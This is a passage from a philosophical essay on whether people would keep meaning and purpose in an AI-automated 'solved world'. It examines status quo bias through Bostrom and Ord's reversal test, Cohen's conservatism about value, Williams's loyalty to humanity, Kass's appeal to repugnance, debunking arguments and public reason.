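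However, relationships provide these purposes only as long as people want each other. The podcast's host says a friend of his still prefers to discuss her problems with him but already prefers an AI system to some of her other friends. Bostrom expects artificial companions to become more charming than most people. He admits that the idea provokes disgust but wants to find out whether the disgust is justified or a prejudice. If children grew up preferring such companions, their parents' stories would no longer be something only a parent could give. The children might not feel any loss, but their contentment could be an adaptive preference, so it wouldn't show that nothing had been lost.

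Much of what friends do for each other also depends on need. They lend money, visit each other in hospital and help each other move house. In a world without illness or shortage, friends would still care about each other but would have fewer ways to show it.

In his other reply, Bostrom rejects the demand that people produce something good. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which a solved world would give us more opportunity to do. In Bostrom's theory, a meaningful life has a purpose that takes up much of it and lies beyond everyday concerns. Devotion to God or to beauty could qualify, even if it changes nothing in the world.

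Many monks and scholars have lived roughly this way, and few people think their lives were meaningless. But Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any loss of meaning, without explaining how to weigh them against it. Someone who agrees with Metz can therefore accept everything Bostrom writes about the delights of the solved world and still think its people lack something important.

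### What the evidence on work shows

Researchers can't observe a society without work, but they can study what work gives people apart from money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied this among 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. They had no legal right to work there, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. On a standard questionnaire, 78% scored as depressed.

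The researchers randomly divided the refugees into three groups. One group got a part-time job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. They earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. A second group received the same amount just for answering a short weekly survey, and a third received 50 taka for the survey.

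Compared with the third group, the workers improved by 0.21 units on an index that combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth. The cash group improved by only 0.06, which could have been chance. The workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, and they did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. At the end, the researchers offered them one more week of work. About 70% were willing to do it unpaid, and 55% preferred the unpaid work to answering a short survey for 200 taka, which was about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

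Hussam and colleagues also tried to find out why the work helped. A calendar of working days, meant to give people's weeks more structure, made no difference. Those who had been most idle beforehand did not benefit more, and the workers' extra conversations took place mainly on days off. The clearest clue was that workers saw themselves as more valuable to their families. A job raised this sense of worth among both men and women. Cash without a job also raised it among women but lowered it among men.

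These results fit the idea that people need to feel useful, but not the idea that their work must be urgently needed. The researchers had invented the job, and the camp had managed without it. But they told participants that aid organisations could use the information to improve their services, which gave the work a purpose.

The camp differs from a society where little needs doing. Hardly anyone there had a job, but a great deal still needed doing, and people lacked the money and freedom to do it. The men had grown up expecting to support a family, so a handout may have reminded them that they were failing to. In a rich society where nobody earned a living, a man without a job would not be failing anyone. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings.

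Lottery winners are closer to a future of plenty. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 American winners, whose prizes averaged more than $3 million, and found that about 85% had kept working. Those who had won more and cared less about work were more likely to stop. Most winners apparently wanted something from work besides the wage, although the sample was small and winners who had changed their lives completely may have been harder to reach.

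But winning the lottery doesn't make a person's work unnecessary, as automating the economy would. A teacher who wins no longer needs her salary, but her pupils still need a teacher. Automation would leave her with money and nobody to teach. She would also have company, because her friends would be at home too, whereas a lottery winner who stops work spends her weekdays alone.

Company and other people's expectations may matter a great deal. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had already stopped working. Retirement meant that nobody expected them to look for a job any more. Some of the misery of unemployment might therefore disappear if everyone were unemployed. We can't learn from these studies how much would remain, because some people's work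 was still needed in all of them.

### Too much time, or too little

People in a solved world might also live for thousands of years. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that endless life would be unbearable. He took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless and cold to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

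Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a novel or see a child grow up. We have other desires, such as the desire to have a toothache treated, only on the assumption that we will be alive. Williams thought that a person with a stable character would eventually satisfy or exhaust all her categorical desires. If her character kept changing so that she acquired new ones, it would be unclear why she should care now about the stranger she would become.

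One reply is that some pleasures don't wear out. Astral Codex Ten quotes Bostrom's remark that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one she drank a century earlier. That seems right, but tea probably doesn't give anyone a reason to live another thousand years, and Williams was asking for such reasons.

A better reply is that other people's needs keep renewing our desires. A midwife can attend ten thousand births without running out of reasons to attend the next one, because each mother is someone new who needs her. If machines took over her work, she would lose this protection against tedium. Williams's argument therefore has more force in a world without ageing if that world is also automated. People there could edit their minds so that they never felt bored, but Williams would presumably reply that this removed only the symptom, because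 he thought of boredom as something close to seeing that one's surroundings have nothing left to offer.

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that our projects depend on humanity surviving after we die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lifespans, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He also borrows a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity is slowly dying out because people have become infertile, although nobody dies early. Scheffler conjectures that many people would lose heart in both cases. Searching for a cancer cure that will take fifty years to find would seem pointless, and perhaps so would writing novels or teaching history. If he is right, the lives of strangers who don't yet exist matter more to us, in some ways, than our own survival.

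Scheffler offers this as a conjecture about how people would react. Susan Wolf, in a reply printed in the same book, wonders whether the reaction would be justified, since we already know that humanity will end one day, yet we laugh at the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. She suggests that people facing extinction might still find good reasons to comfort and care for each other. But the reaction doesn't seem silly for cancer research, since there would be no patients to cure.

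In a solved world humanity continues, so Scheffler's condition seems to be met. Yet the researcher may still lose heart if machines will find the cure next year whatever she does, because her successors won't need anything from her. A novelist faces a different problem if people change so much that they can no longer understand her books. Scheffler thinks it matters to us whether particular traditions and ways of life survive, as well as whether human beings do. On this view, a transformed future could take away part of what gives present lives their point, even if everyone in it flourished.

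### How much better the future could be

All these worries are about lives like ours with something missing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this badly underestimates how good a good future could be. He writes that going from an improved version of our world to the best possible future would be less like going from a mediocre job to a beach holiday than like waking up.

Carlsmith quotes a comparison by Bostrom. If apes had considered whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed unlimited bananas as an advantage. Humans do have as many bananas as they like, but an ape could not have put music or mathematics on the list. Carlsmith thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they picture utopia as their present lives without the problems.

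Carlsmith's evidence comes from people's best moments. Many of us have had an hour of love or beauty that made ordinary life seem dim, which proves that such experiences are possible. He adds that it would be surprising if they were the best possible, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts and is nowhere near the limits that physics allows. By his own account, the weakest point in this argument is that human values may be too narrow for us to care about anything so different. A vision of the future can also become so grand that it has no content, like a heaven we know nothing about except that it will be wonderful.

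Carlsmith's argument weakens the case against a solved world. Philosophers who can't think of anything meaningful to do there may be in the position of the apes. But the apes might have been right to worry about some of what they would lose. The argument also gives no reason to think that whatever is better will make people useful.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, set up a Council on AI Ethics in 2026, modelled on the bioethics council that Leon Kass once chaired. The council complains in its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), that other committees discuss jobs, bias and the speed of AI development but neglect deeper questions about human meaning and purpose. It wants people to consider who they are and who they hope to become before they decide what to do about AI, though it doesn't expect everyone to reach the same answer.

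Carlsmith thinks we should leave the details of utopia to people much wiser than we are, and make sure they get the chance to choose. That is sensible advice about planets and billion-year lives, but people are already deciding individually whether to let a machine write a wedding speech, comfort a friend or teach a child to argue. If they hand over the activities that make people wise, the generation that has to choose may be no wiser than ours.

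## Whether attachment to existing human values is a bias

Someone who would rather keep the present world than exchange it for a much improved one may have noticed a real loss, or may simply be used to what she has. People often prefer an arrangement mainly because it is already in place. In one Californian survey, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to reliable power, and the other to a cheaper supply that failed more often. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6% of each chose the other group's service.

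Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this survey as evidence of status quo bias, a term they reserve for irrational preferences. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half must have received the gift they would not have chosen. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which need not be irrational. It is a mistake, however, to think an option is better for the world simply because it is the present one.

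### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Critics fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would then be good to lower everyone's intelligence a little, by an equally safe method. Nearly all of them would say no. This commits them to the view that a small change in either direction would make things worse. That would be a surprising coincidence, because intelligence could have settled at many other levels, and few of those can be better than the levels just above and below them.

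The reversal test generalises this question. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, and also rejects a change in the opposite direction, she has to explain why the present level can't be improved. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics came close to testing its own views in this way. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long. It then wrote that it did not want shorter lives, but did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse should give an argument for this, which the council did not do.

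Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation that could satisfy the test. One is that evolution has already brought the trait to its best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They doubt this holds for intelligence. Our distant ancestors didn't need to read or do arithmetic, and a bigger brain used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous. Evolution also selects for leaving descendants rather than for living well.

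Another explanation is that making the change would be too disruptive. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might not be worth the trouble. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but they would only have to do it once, and the benefits would last. If everyone became four inches taller, however, clothes, cars and buildings would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much. So a person can reasonably want people to be neither taller nor shorter.

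The change may also be risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics.

The fourth explanation appeals to effects on particular people. Some philosophers hold that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, but that we have no general moral reason to create new people with better lives. A greatly enhanced adult might also become a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But children change drastically as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

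### Poison in the water

A second thought experiment, the double reversal test, is meant to take account of all four explanations at once. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. People should surely take the therapy.

Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will recover from the damage, keep the benefit of the therapy, and end up cleverer than before. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should add fresh poison to keep their intelligence at its current level, and think this would be absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it should also be good to raise it in a world that never had any poison, because the outcome is the same.

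The story separates two meanings of "the status quo": the present level of something, and what will happen if nobody interferes. In the original debate, both count against enhancement. When the poison is about to disappear, only the present level counts against letting intelligence rise, and hardly anyone finds that reason persuasive. People would presumably also refuse a harmless pill that kept their intelligence where it was, so they are probably not just objecting to poisoning anyone.

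### Whether dignity can go up or down

Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognise. The test requires a quantity that can rise or fall, and not every tacit value is one.

Dignity as a quality comes in degrees, so if someone opposes a calming drug because it would make people too composed, we can ask whether people should be less composed than they are now. Dignity as a status has no degrees, since everyone has it equally. A follower of Kant would object to showing people less respect than their status requires, but she passes the test because she can easily explain why and would welcome more respect for anyone who now gets too little.

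Self-government is partly a matter of degree. Citizens could decide more questions by referendum or leave more of them to officials, and someone who opposes both changes should explain what is good about the present mixture. She might say that people become passive if they decide nothing and get no rest if they vote every evening. That shows that the best amount lies in between, but not that her country has found it. However, someone can oppose the managed society without thinking that the present amount is ideal, since she may want far more self-government than she has.

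The reversal test is hardest to apply to being human, because replacing humanity with something better has no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include the best level. One could test memory, lifespan and temper separately, but someone might welcome each change on its own and still object to the combined result.

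The tests also deal only with consequences. If parents wrong a child by designing her, they wrong her even when she turns out well. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get. Bostrom and Ord accept that his objection may pass their test, since he seems to think that parents already control their children too much.

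### Cohen's defence of existing value

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher best known for his work on Marx and equality, defended an attitude he called conservative near the end of his life. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) described it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. His view is now known as conservatism about value.

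One of Cohen's examples was All Souls, the Oxford college where he worked. He thought that if reformers could make it better at promoting research only by destroying its identity, they should leave it alone. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, point out that this doesn't rule out all reform. The college has added buildings, installed electricity and replaced quills with computers without becoming a different institution, whereas turning the chapel into a gym would threaten its identity.

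Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. A thing has particular value when it deserves to be valued as the particular thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could have made a better statue, but only by destroying his *David* for the material. Someone who tells him to go ahead values *David* only for the beauty it contains, and would sacrifice it for something more beautiful. A thing has personal value when it matters because of its relation to a particular person. A bride may keep her wedding dress for the rest of her life, though she could buy a finer one and nobody else would want it.

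Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He thought we have reason to preserve them as they are because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason because "they are us". Suppose we could replace humanity with beings who were wiser, kinder and happier. On a view that counts only how much value there is, we should do it if the gain exceeded the loss. On Cohen's view, we would be destroying something valuable to get something else, and the successors' superiority would not by itself justify that. He wrote that he would not even want to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes us the creatures we cherish.

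This defence of humanity has an advantage over the appeals to human nature made by critics such as Kass and Fukuyama, because it does not require showing that evolution produced something specially good. As Pugh and colleagues note, if we had evolved differently, Cohen would have had the same reason to preserve that other nature.

Cohen's argument faces a difficulty because humanity might end without anyone being destroyed. If parents had better and better children, the present generation would still die at the usual age. The argument therefore has to treat humanity as something that outlives its members, as a college outlives its fellows. Pugh and colleagues think this idea has some content but is hard to define. They suggest that a world in which all new babies were girls would be too sharp a break with human life so far, even if that world were better.

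They also argue that conservatism can support enhancement. A drug that delayed ageing would preserve memory, hearing and strength, much as a mason preserves an old building by replacing worn stone. A man whose envy is ruining his marriage might take a drug to cure the envy. He would lose a trait but keep his marriage, which he values far more.

### Whether the bias can be rational

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses Cohen's principle to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes rational. Unlike Bostrom and Ord, he leaves open whether status quo bias is a mistake.

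Attachment to existing values is often a bias. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, without accidents, expense or confusion. The fact that people now drive on the left seems to be no reason to refuse. But in the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job would have reason to want his first family back even if the second were just as good. His children had value of their own that could be preserved, whereas the side of the road has none. So the reason to keep something is its own value rather than the mere fact that it exists, although it must exist to be kept.

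Critics of higher intelligence can use this idea to answer the reversal test by arguing that a change in either direction would damage existing ways of life, which counts against both changes. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the damage.

The double reversal test is harder to answer. When the poison is about to disappear, people have built their lives around their present intelligence, so a conservative has the same reason as before to keep it at that level, even if that requires the harmless pill. If she admits that the gain would be worth the disruption then, she should admit that a similar gain is worth a similar disruption today. She could reply that causing a loss is worse than letting one happen, but her objection would then rest on that distinction rather than on the value of what exists.

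Nebel's view also implies that conservatives who opposed a replacement should change sides once it succeeds, because they then have reason to protect the new beings. This is consistent, since what there is to preserve has changed. But it means we cannot use conservatism to judge which of two societies is better, because it gives the people in each a reason to keep the one they have.

Nebel offers no new argument for Cohen's principle, so he has shown only that the bias is sometimes rational if the principle is true. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that the principle is just status quo bias stated as a theory. If people are prone to overvalue whatever exists, we should expect them to find such a principle appealing whether or not it is true. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, is more sympathetic to the bias and suggests that such inclinations probably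 have some lasting adaptive value. But even if they helped our ancestors survive, they may be a poor guide to choices our ancestors never faced.

One way to tell a bias from a good reason is to ask people who have no stake in the matter. A newcomer to California would presumably not share either group's loyalty to its electricity service. Yet someone who has never been to Florence may be appalled by the idea of melting down its bronzes to make better ones. This suggests that at least some conservative judgements are about the thing itself rather than what the judge is used to.

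Even so, she may not need Cohen's principle to explain it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. The old bronze would then be worth more than its beauty alone, and the new one would have to be better by at least that extra value to justify melting the old one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies instead on the fact that people become attached to things in their lives and that breaking the attachment hurts. On that account, the reason to preserve humanity depends on someone being attached to it, so it would be weaker in a generation that looked forward to its successors.

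### Which side to take

No human being is neutral about whether humanity should continue. Bernard Williams thought this mattered and discussed it in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. Most people think that being human is in itself a reason for special concern. Williams's example, according to the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, was a human being trapped in a burning building, to whom we send help without first asking how intelligent he is. Peter Singer and other critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism.

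Williams imagined the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and very well informed about our history. They conclude that we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Some people might feel obliged to agree if the aliens' reasoning seemed sound. Williams thought the question left to ask was "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research blog post about animal experiments, applies this question to an attack by malevolent aliens. Anyone may resist such an attack, but Williams's aliens are harder to refuse because they want nothing for themselves and may even be right about the results.

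He answered that we can side with humanity without claiming that human beings matter more to the universe than other creatures do. They matter more to us, and we are the ones deciding. In remarks quoted by the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said the critics are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". They imagine a cosmic point of view, which nobody occupies, from which our loyalty looks like favouritism.

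The obvious objection is that a segregationist in Alabama could have put the same question to a white neighbour who supported civil rights. He too could have said that he was making no claims about the universe, only standing by his own people. Williams had replied to this comparison in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), arguing that Black people and women can take part in deciding how a society should treat them, so treating the decision as belonging to white men is already a prejudice. Animals can't take part, so only people can work out whether they are treating animals well or badly.

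In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argued that Williams underestimated speciesism's likeness to racism and ignored how arbitrary it is that someone belongs to a particular species. Arbitrariness alone is not a strong objection. A woman's parents are also an accident of birth, and few people blame her for caring about them more than about strangers.

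But Williams's 1985 reply doesn't fit his own aliens, who can argue, listen and object, as posthumans could. If either lived peacefully among us and we denied them a vote because they were not human, we would be doing what he condemned in racists. Loyalty to humanity is easier to defend when the aliens propose to get rid of us. People who resist them are asking to be left alive, whereas the segregationist's neighbours threatened nobody's existence and asked only for rights he already had. Loyalty to humanity can therefore justify resisting replacement, but it can't justify denying others equal standing.

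Even then it has limits. Some Germans hoped their own country would lose the Second World War, and most people now admire them for it. But they could expect Germany to survive defeat, whereas the aliens offer humanity no such prospect.

Williams also feared that people who want to improve humanity may really hate it. That may be true of some, but Pugh and colleagues answer that improving something differs from replacing it. A father who sends his daughter to school, for example, does not wish he had a different child.

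### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen held that enough extra value could justify replacing an existing thing, though we should still regret the loss. He also thought that justice always takes priority over preserving what exists. Pugh and colleagues note that this exception could be very large, because he believed that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, and being born with little talent is bad luck. By his own principles, he might have had to support genetic enhancement for the people who had least.

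He gave no general rule for how much value a new thing must have to make up for the loss of an old one. In a draft that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*, he explained that philosophers like him care more about "what ingredients should go into the cake" than about the proportions. Harry objects that how much one value matters compared with another is surely a philosophical question too. Thomas Hurka, commenting on the post, says that philosophers do discuss in general terms how equality weighs against welfare, for example, but may be no better than anyone else at making exact comparisons.

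A fixed rate would also have fitted badly with the rest of Cohen's view, because it would again treat the statue as a container for value, only with slightly more value in it. If *David* were worth its beauty plus a 20% bonus for existing, anyone who could replace it with something 21% more beautiful would be entitled to destroy it.

A fixed rate has odd results for humanity as well. Suppose that a conservative accepts a replacement only if it is at least 20% better. She would turn down successors who were 10% better than us every time someone offered them. But ten successive improvements of 10% compound to about 160%, and she would have to accept successors that much better if they arrived all at once. She would therefore refuse to replace humanity with successors much like us, but agree to replace it with very different ones. Pugh and colleagues suggest the opposite priority, since they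 think that sudden and radical changes are more likely than gradual ones to break our connection with our history.

Even without a rate for trading existing value against greater value, Cohen's principle gives us a reason not to make way for successors who would be only slightly better than we are. It offers much less guidance about the future Carlsmith describes, whose inhabitants might be unimaginably better off than we are. To defend keeping humanity as it is even then, a conservative would need to treat humanity's claim as nearly absolute, which Cohen refused to do, or rely on loyalty, as Williams did.

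Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a strong argument against people who oppose a modest, safe improvement and can't explain what is wrong with it. It is weaker against people who object to replacing humanity altogether, because it works best on small changes. But both groups may be unable to say what they fear losing, and under the test that inability is a reason to suspect bias.

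## Whether a value that cannot be explained should count

A woman opposes the managed society, in which kind administrators run everything, but she can't say what is wrong with it. A critic might think it acceptable for officials to ignore her if she can't explain what she values about self-government, or if no one is better off for having it.

### Kass on repugnance

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe. Many people called the idea of cloning humans revolting or grotesque. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) defended this reaction even in people who could not explain it. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, but wrote that in crucial cases "repugnance is the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included father-daughter incest, mutilating a corpse and eating human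 flesh. He thought no argument could be fully adequate to the horror of these acts, and that we would rightly distrust someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks.

Kass also listed rape and murder, but the teaching notes *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)* suggest that their horror is easy to explain. Anyone can say what rape does to its victim. That explanation can be complete even if it sounds flat beside the horror.

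A case from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suits Kass better. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) recounts how Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly say that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or mention emotional harm and then remember that there was none. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

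There were better reasons to object, though. Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that the night would do them no harm, so the good outcome doesn't show that the risk was wise. A rule against sex within families may also protect children best if nobody makes exceptions. People can hold a sensible value and still struggle to defend it on the spot.

Kass gave reasons against cloning that other people can examine. He argued that a clone would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes, that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and that it would give parents despotic power over who their children are. He also argued that the first attempts would be unethical experiments, since Dolly's makers had transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. But he wanted repugnance to count as well. He treated widespread horror as evidence of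 a violation, and put the whole burden of argument on anyone who called that horror timidity or superstition.

A friend asked Kass to imagine that humans had always reproduced asexually and that inventors were now offering them sex. Would he defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? Kass replied that human life could never have arisen without sexual reproduction. He may be right, but one can still suspect that he would have found deep meaning in whatever was natural.

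### Practical knowledge

The philosopher Michael Oakeshott offers a better argument for trusting what people can't explain. In his essay "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but a baker also knows when dough feels right, which an apprentice learns by working beside him. Oakeshott thought politics depends on practical knowledge too, and that reformers often mistake the part they can write down for the whole.

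The political scientist James Scott describes several results of this mistake in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), including one in Tanzania. Between 1973 and 1976, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to have schools, clinics and clean water, and to farm by modern methods. Officials placed many villages along roads, which left some farmers a long walk from their fields. They also discouraged practices such as growing several crops in one field, which looked untidy but reduced the risk of losing everything. When families refused to move, officials sometimes destroyed their houses. Food production fell, partly because of drought, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. More children did go to school, but farmers who had moved to unfamiliar land could no longer use much of what they knew about soil and rain.

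Some of those farmers probably couldn't have explained their methods, just as Polanyi's cyclist couldn't explain his balance, but years of harvests had tested what they knew. Customs about burial or marriage face a slower and vaguer test. Cloning had faced none, because nobody had raised a clone, so Oakeshott's argument doesn't support Kass's verdict on it. The argument does support caution about breaking up practices that people already live by. If the woman who opposes the managed society has spent twenty years on a town council, her unease may rest on something she learned there, but her unease about living for a thousand years can't rest on experience in that way.

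### Repugnance that proved to be prejudice

Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Sixteen states still banned such marriages in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the bans in a case brought by Richard and Mildred Loving. A Virginia judge had earlier refused to overturn the couple's conviction, writing that God had put the races on separate continents and did not mean them to mix. Many people who agreed with him felt a revulsion as immediate as the kind Kass describes.

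Philosophers have made similar mistakes. *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (Greene, 2007) begins with a passage in which Kant discusses masturbation, which he considered an unnatural use of one's sexual attributes. Kant wrote that its wrongness strikes everyone who thinks of it, but admitted that this wrongness was not so easy to demonstrate by reason. Few readers would now agree that it strikes everyone as wrong.

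The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that disgust is an especially bad guide to law, because people have often directed it at groups such as Jews and gay men. Kass could reply that people sometimes lose their disgust and are worse for it. He may be right, but wise repugnance and prejudice feel the same to the person who has them, so she can't tell from the feeling alone which she has.

In a later interview, reproduced in The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, Kass made a more modest claim. He called repugnance a kind of wake-up call and said that passions like it contain a "germ of insight". The history of prejudice doesn't refute this, because someone can take repugnance seriously as a warning and then find that nothing is wrong.

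### Debunking arguments

Singer and Greene try to find out which moral reactions deserve trust by asking where they came from. They use what philosophers call debunking arguments, which have roughly this form:

1. A certain process caused people to hold a belief.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence that it is true.

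A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to show the right temperature, but nobody learns anything by reading it.

Singer's main example is a pair of stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it right to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead, but wrong to stop it by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the killing was direct and at close range. The minority who approved of such killing also took longer to answer.

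Singer infers that we recoil from pushing the stranger because we evolved strong feelings about close-range violence, the only way our ancestors could kill each other. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago.

This matters for dignity as status, because a follower of Kant would say that pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means. Singer replies with a case in which the trolley is diverted onto a loop and stops only because it hits the stranger there. Most people accept diverting it, although this also uses him as a means. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reports that Greene concludes more broadly that philosophers like Kant construct flimsy justifications for what their emotions would have told them anyway.

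Berker argues that none of this discredits the emotional reactions. Calling them unreliable because they are emotional assumes what Singer and Greene need to prove. Greene's evidence includes patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain, but many people with such damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so it would be odd to advise everyone to judge more like them. Evolution presumably also shaped our ability to judge that five deaths are worse than one. And when Singer says it makes no moral difference whether a killing is close and personal, he relies on a moral intuition that no brain scan could confirm. Heinzelmann (2018) adds in *Deontology defended* that the evidence fits at least as well with the view that emotion determines all moral judgements, including those Greene trusts.

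Singer replies by appealing to the principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Evolution gave us little concern for strangers as such, so he thinks this principle comes from reason. But even if he is right, the principle doesn't define an individual's good. A hedonist believes it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and the appeal of pleasure has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants. The hedonist could answer that he knows pleasure is good simply by feeling it, but Kass says something similar about horror.

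The philosopher Richard Joyce applies the argument to all moral beliefs, so if it discredits Kass's, it discredits Singer's too. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains his point that scientists can describe how our moral sense evolved without assuming that any moral belief is true. Darwin suggested that if we had evolved to live like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* suggests that recognising moral truths may have helped to form our moral beliefs, just as recognising mathematical truths helps to form our beliefs about arithmetic. That would answer Joyce, but it will reassure only people who already think we can recognise moral truths.

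Debunking works better against particular beliefs than against morality as a whole. Many white Virginians felt horror at mixed marriages because they grew up under institutions that depended on keeping the races apart, and those institutions would have taught the horror whether or not such marriages did any harm. This explanation gives no reason to doubt the rest of morality. A critic who wants to dismiss someone's attachment to self-government needs an equally specific explanation of it, not just the fact that human beings evolved.

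### Reasons that others can assess

Even people with sound values may not be entitled to impose them on others. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that when citizens decide the basic terms of their society, they owe each other reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Someone may oppose slavery because of her faith, for example, but she should also be able to argue against it without relying on her faith.

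Kass complained that members of public bioethics commissions had found only utilitarian language acceptable to everyone. The New Atlantis' *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics* describes another difficulty for people like him. It calls the feelings that protect our deepest taboos "wise but not explicit", and reports a sense that it is better not to unravel them in public. But if their defenders keep quiet about them, other citizens have nothing to assess. IEET's *Who’s Afraid of the Brave New World?* argues that people who want to ban cloning because it might lead to a Brave New World must say exactly what is wrong with that society and show that it is likely to arise without a ban.

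The fact that many people hold a value they cannot explain can be a public reason to consult them, or to spend something to spare their feelings, but not to stop others from living as they choose. Anyone can check with a survey how widely the value is held, and officials who plan to flood a graveyard should want to know how much distress they will cause. Some scholars would even count what people are willing to pay to see their moral commitments respected. But a value's popularity gives someone who doesn't share it no way to judge whether it is right. In 1958, popularity would have supported the bans on interracial marriage.

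People who propose a change must also give reasons for it. If a government wanted to abolish elections because health and happiness would stay the same without them, it couldn't justify this to citizens just by pointing out that they had failed to explain their objections. Kass was wrong to put the whole burden of argument on one side, but much of it falls on those who would impose an irreversible change on everyone.

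### Whether anyone is better off

The critic's second test comes from welfarism, which Mulgan's *Utilitarianism* defines as the view that only the welfare of individuals determines how good an outcome is. One attraction of this view is that it exposes pointless cruelty. The bans on mixed marriage made couples miserable and improved nobody's life beyond sparing some people's feelings. People have also sacrificed each other to national honour and racial purity, and asking who benefits is a good way to challenge such sacrifices.

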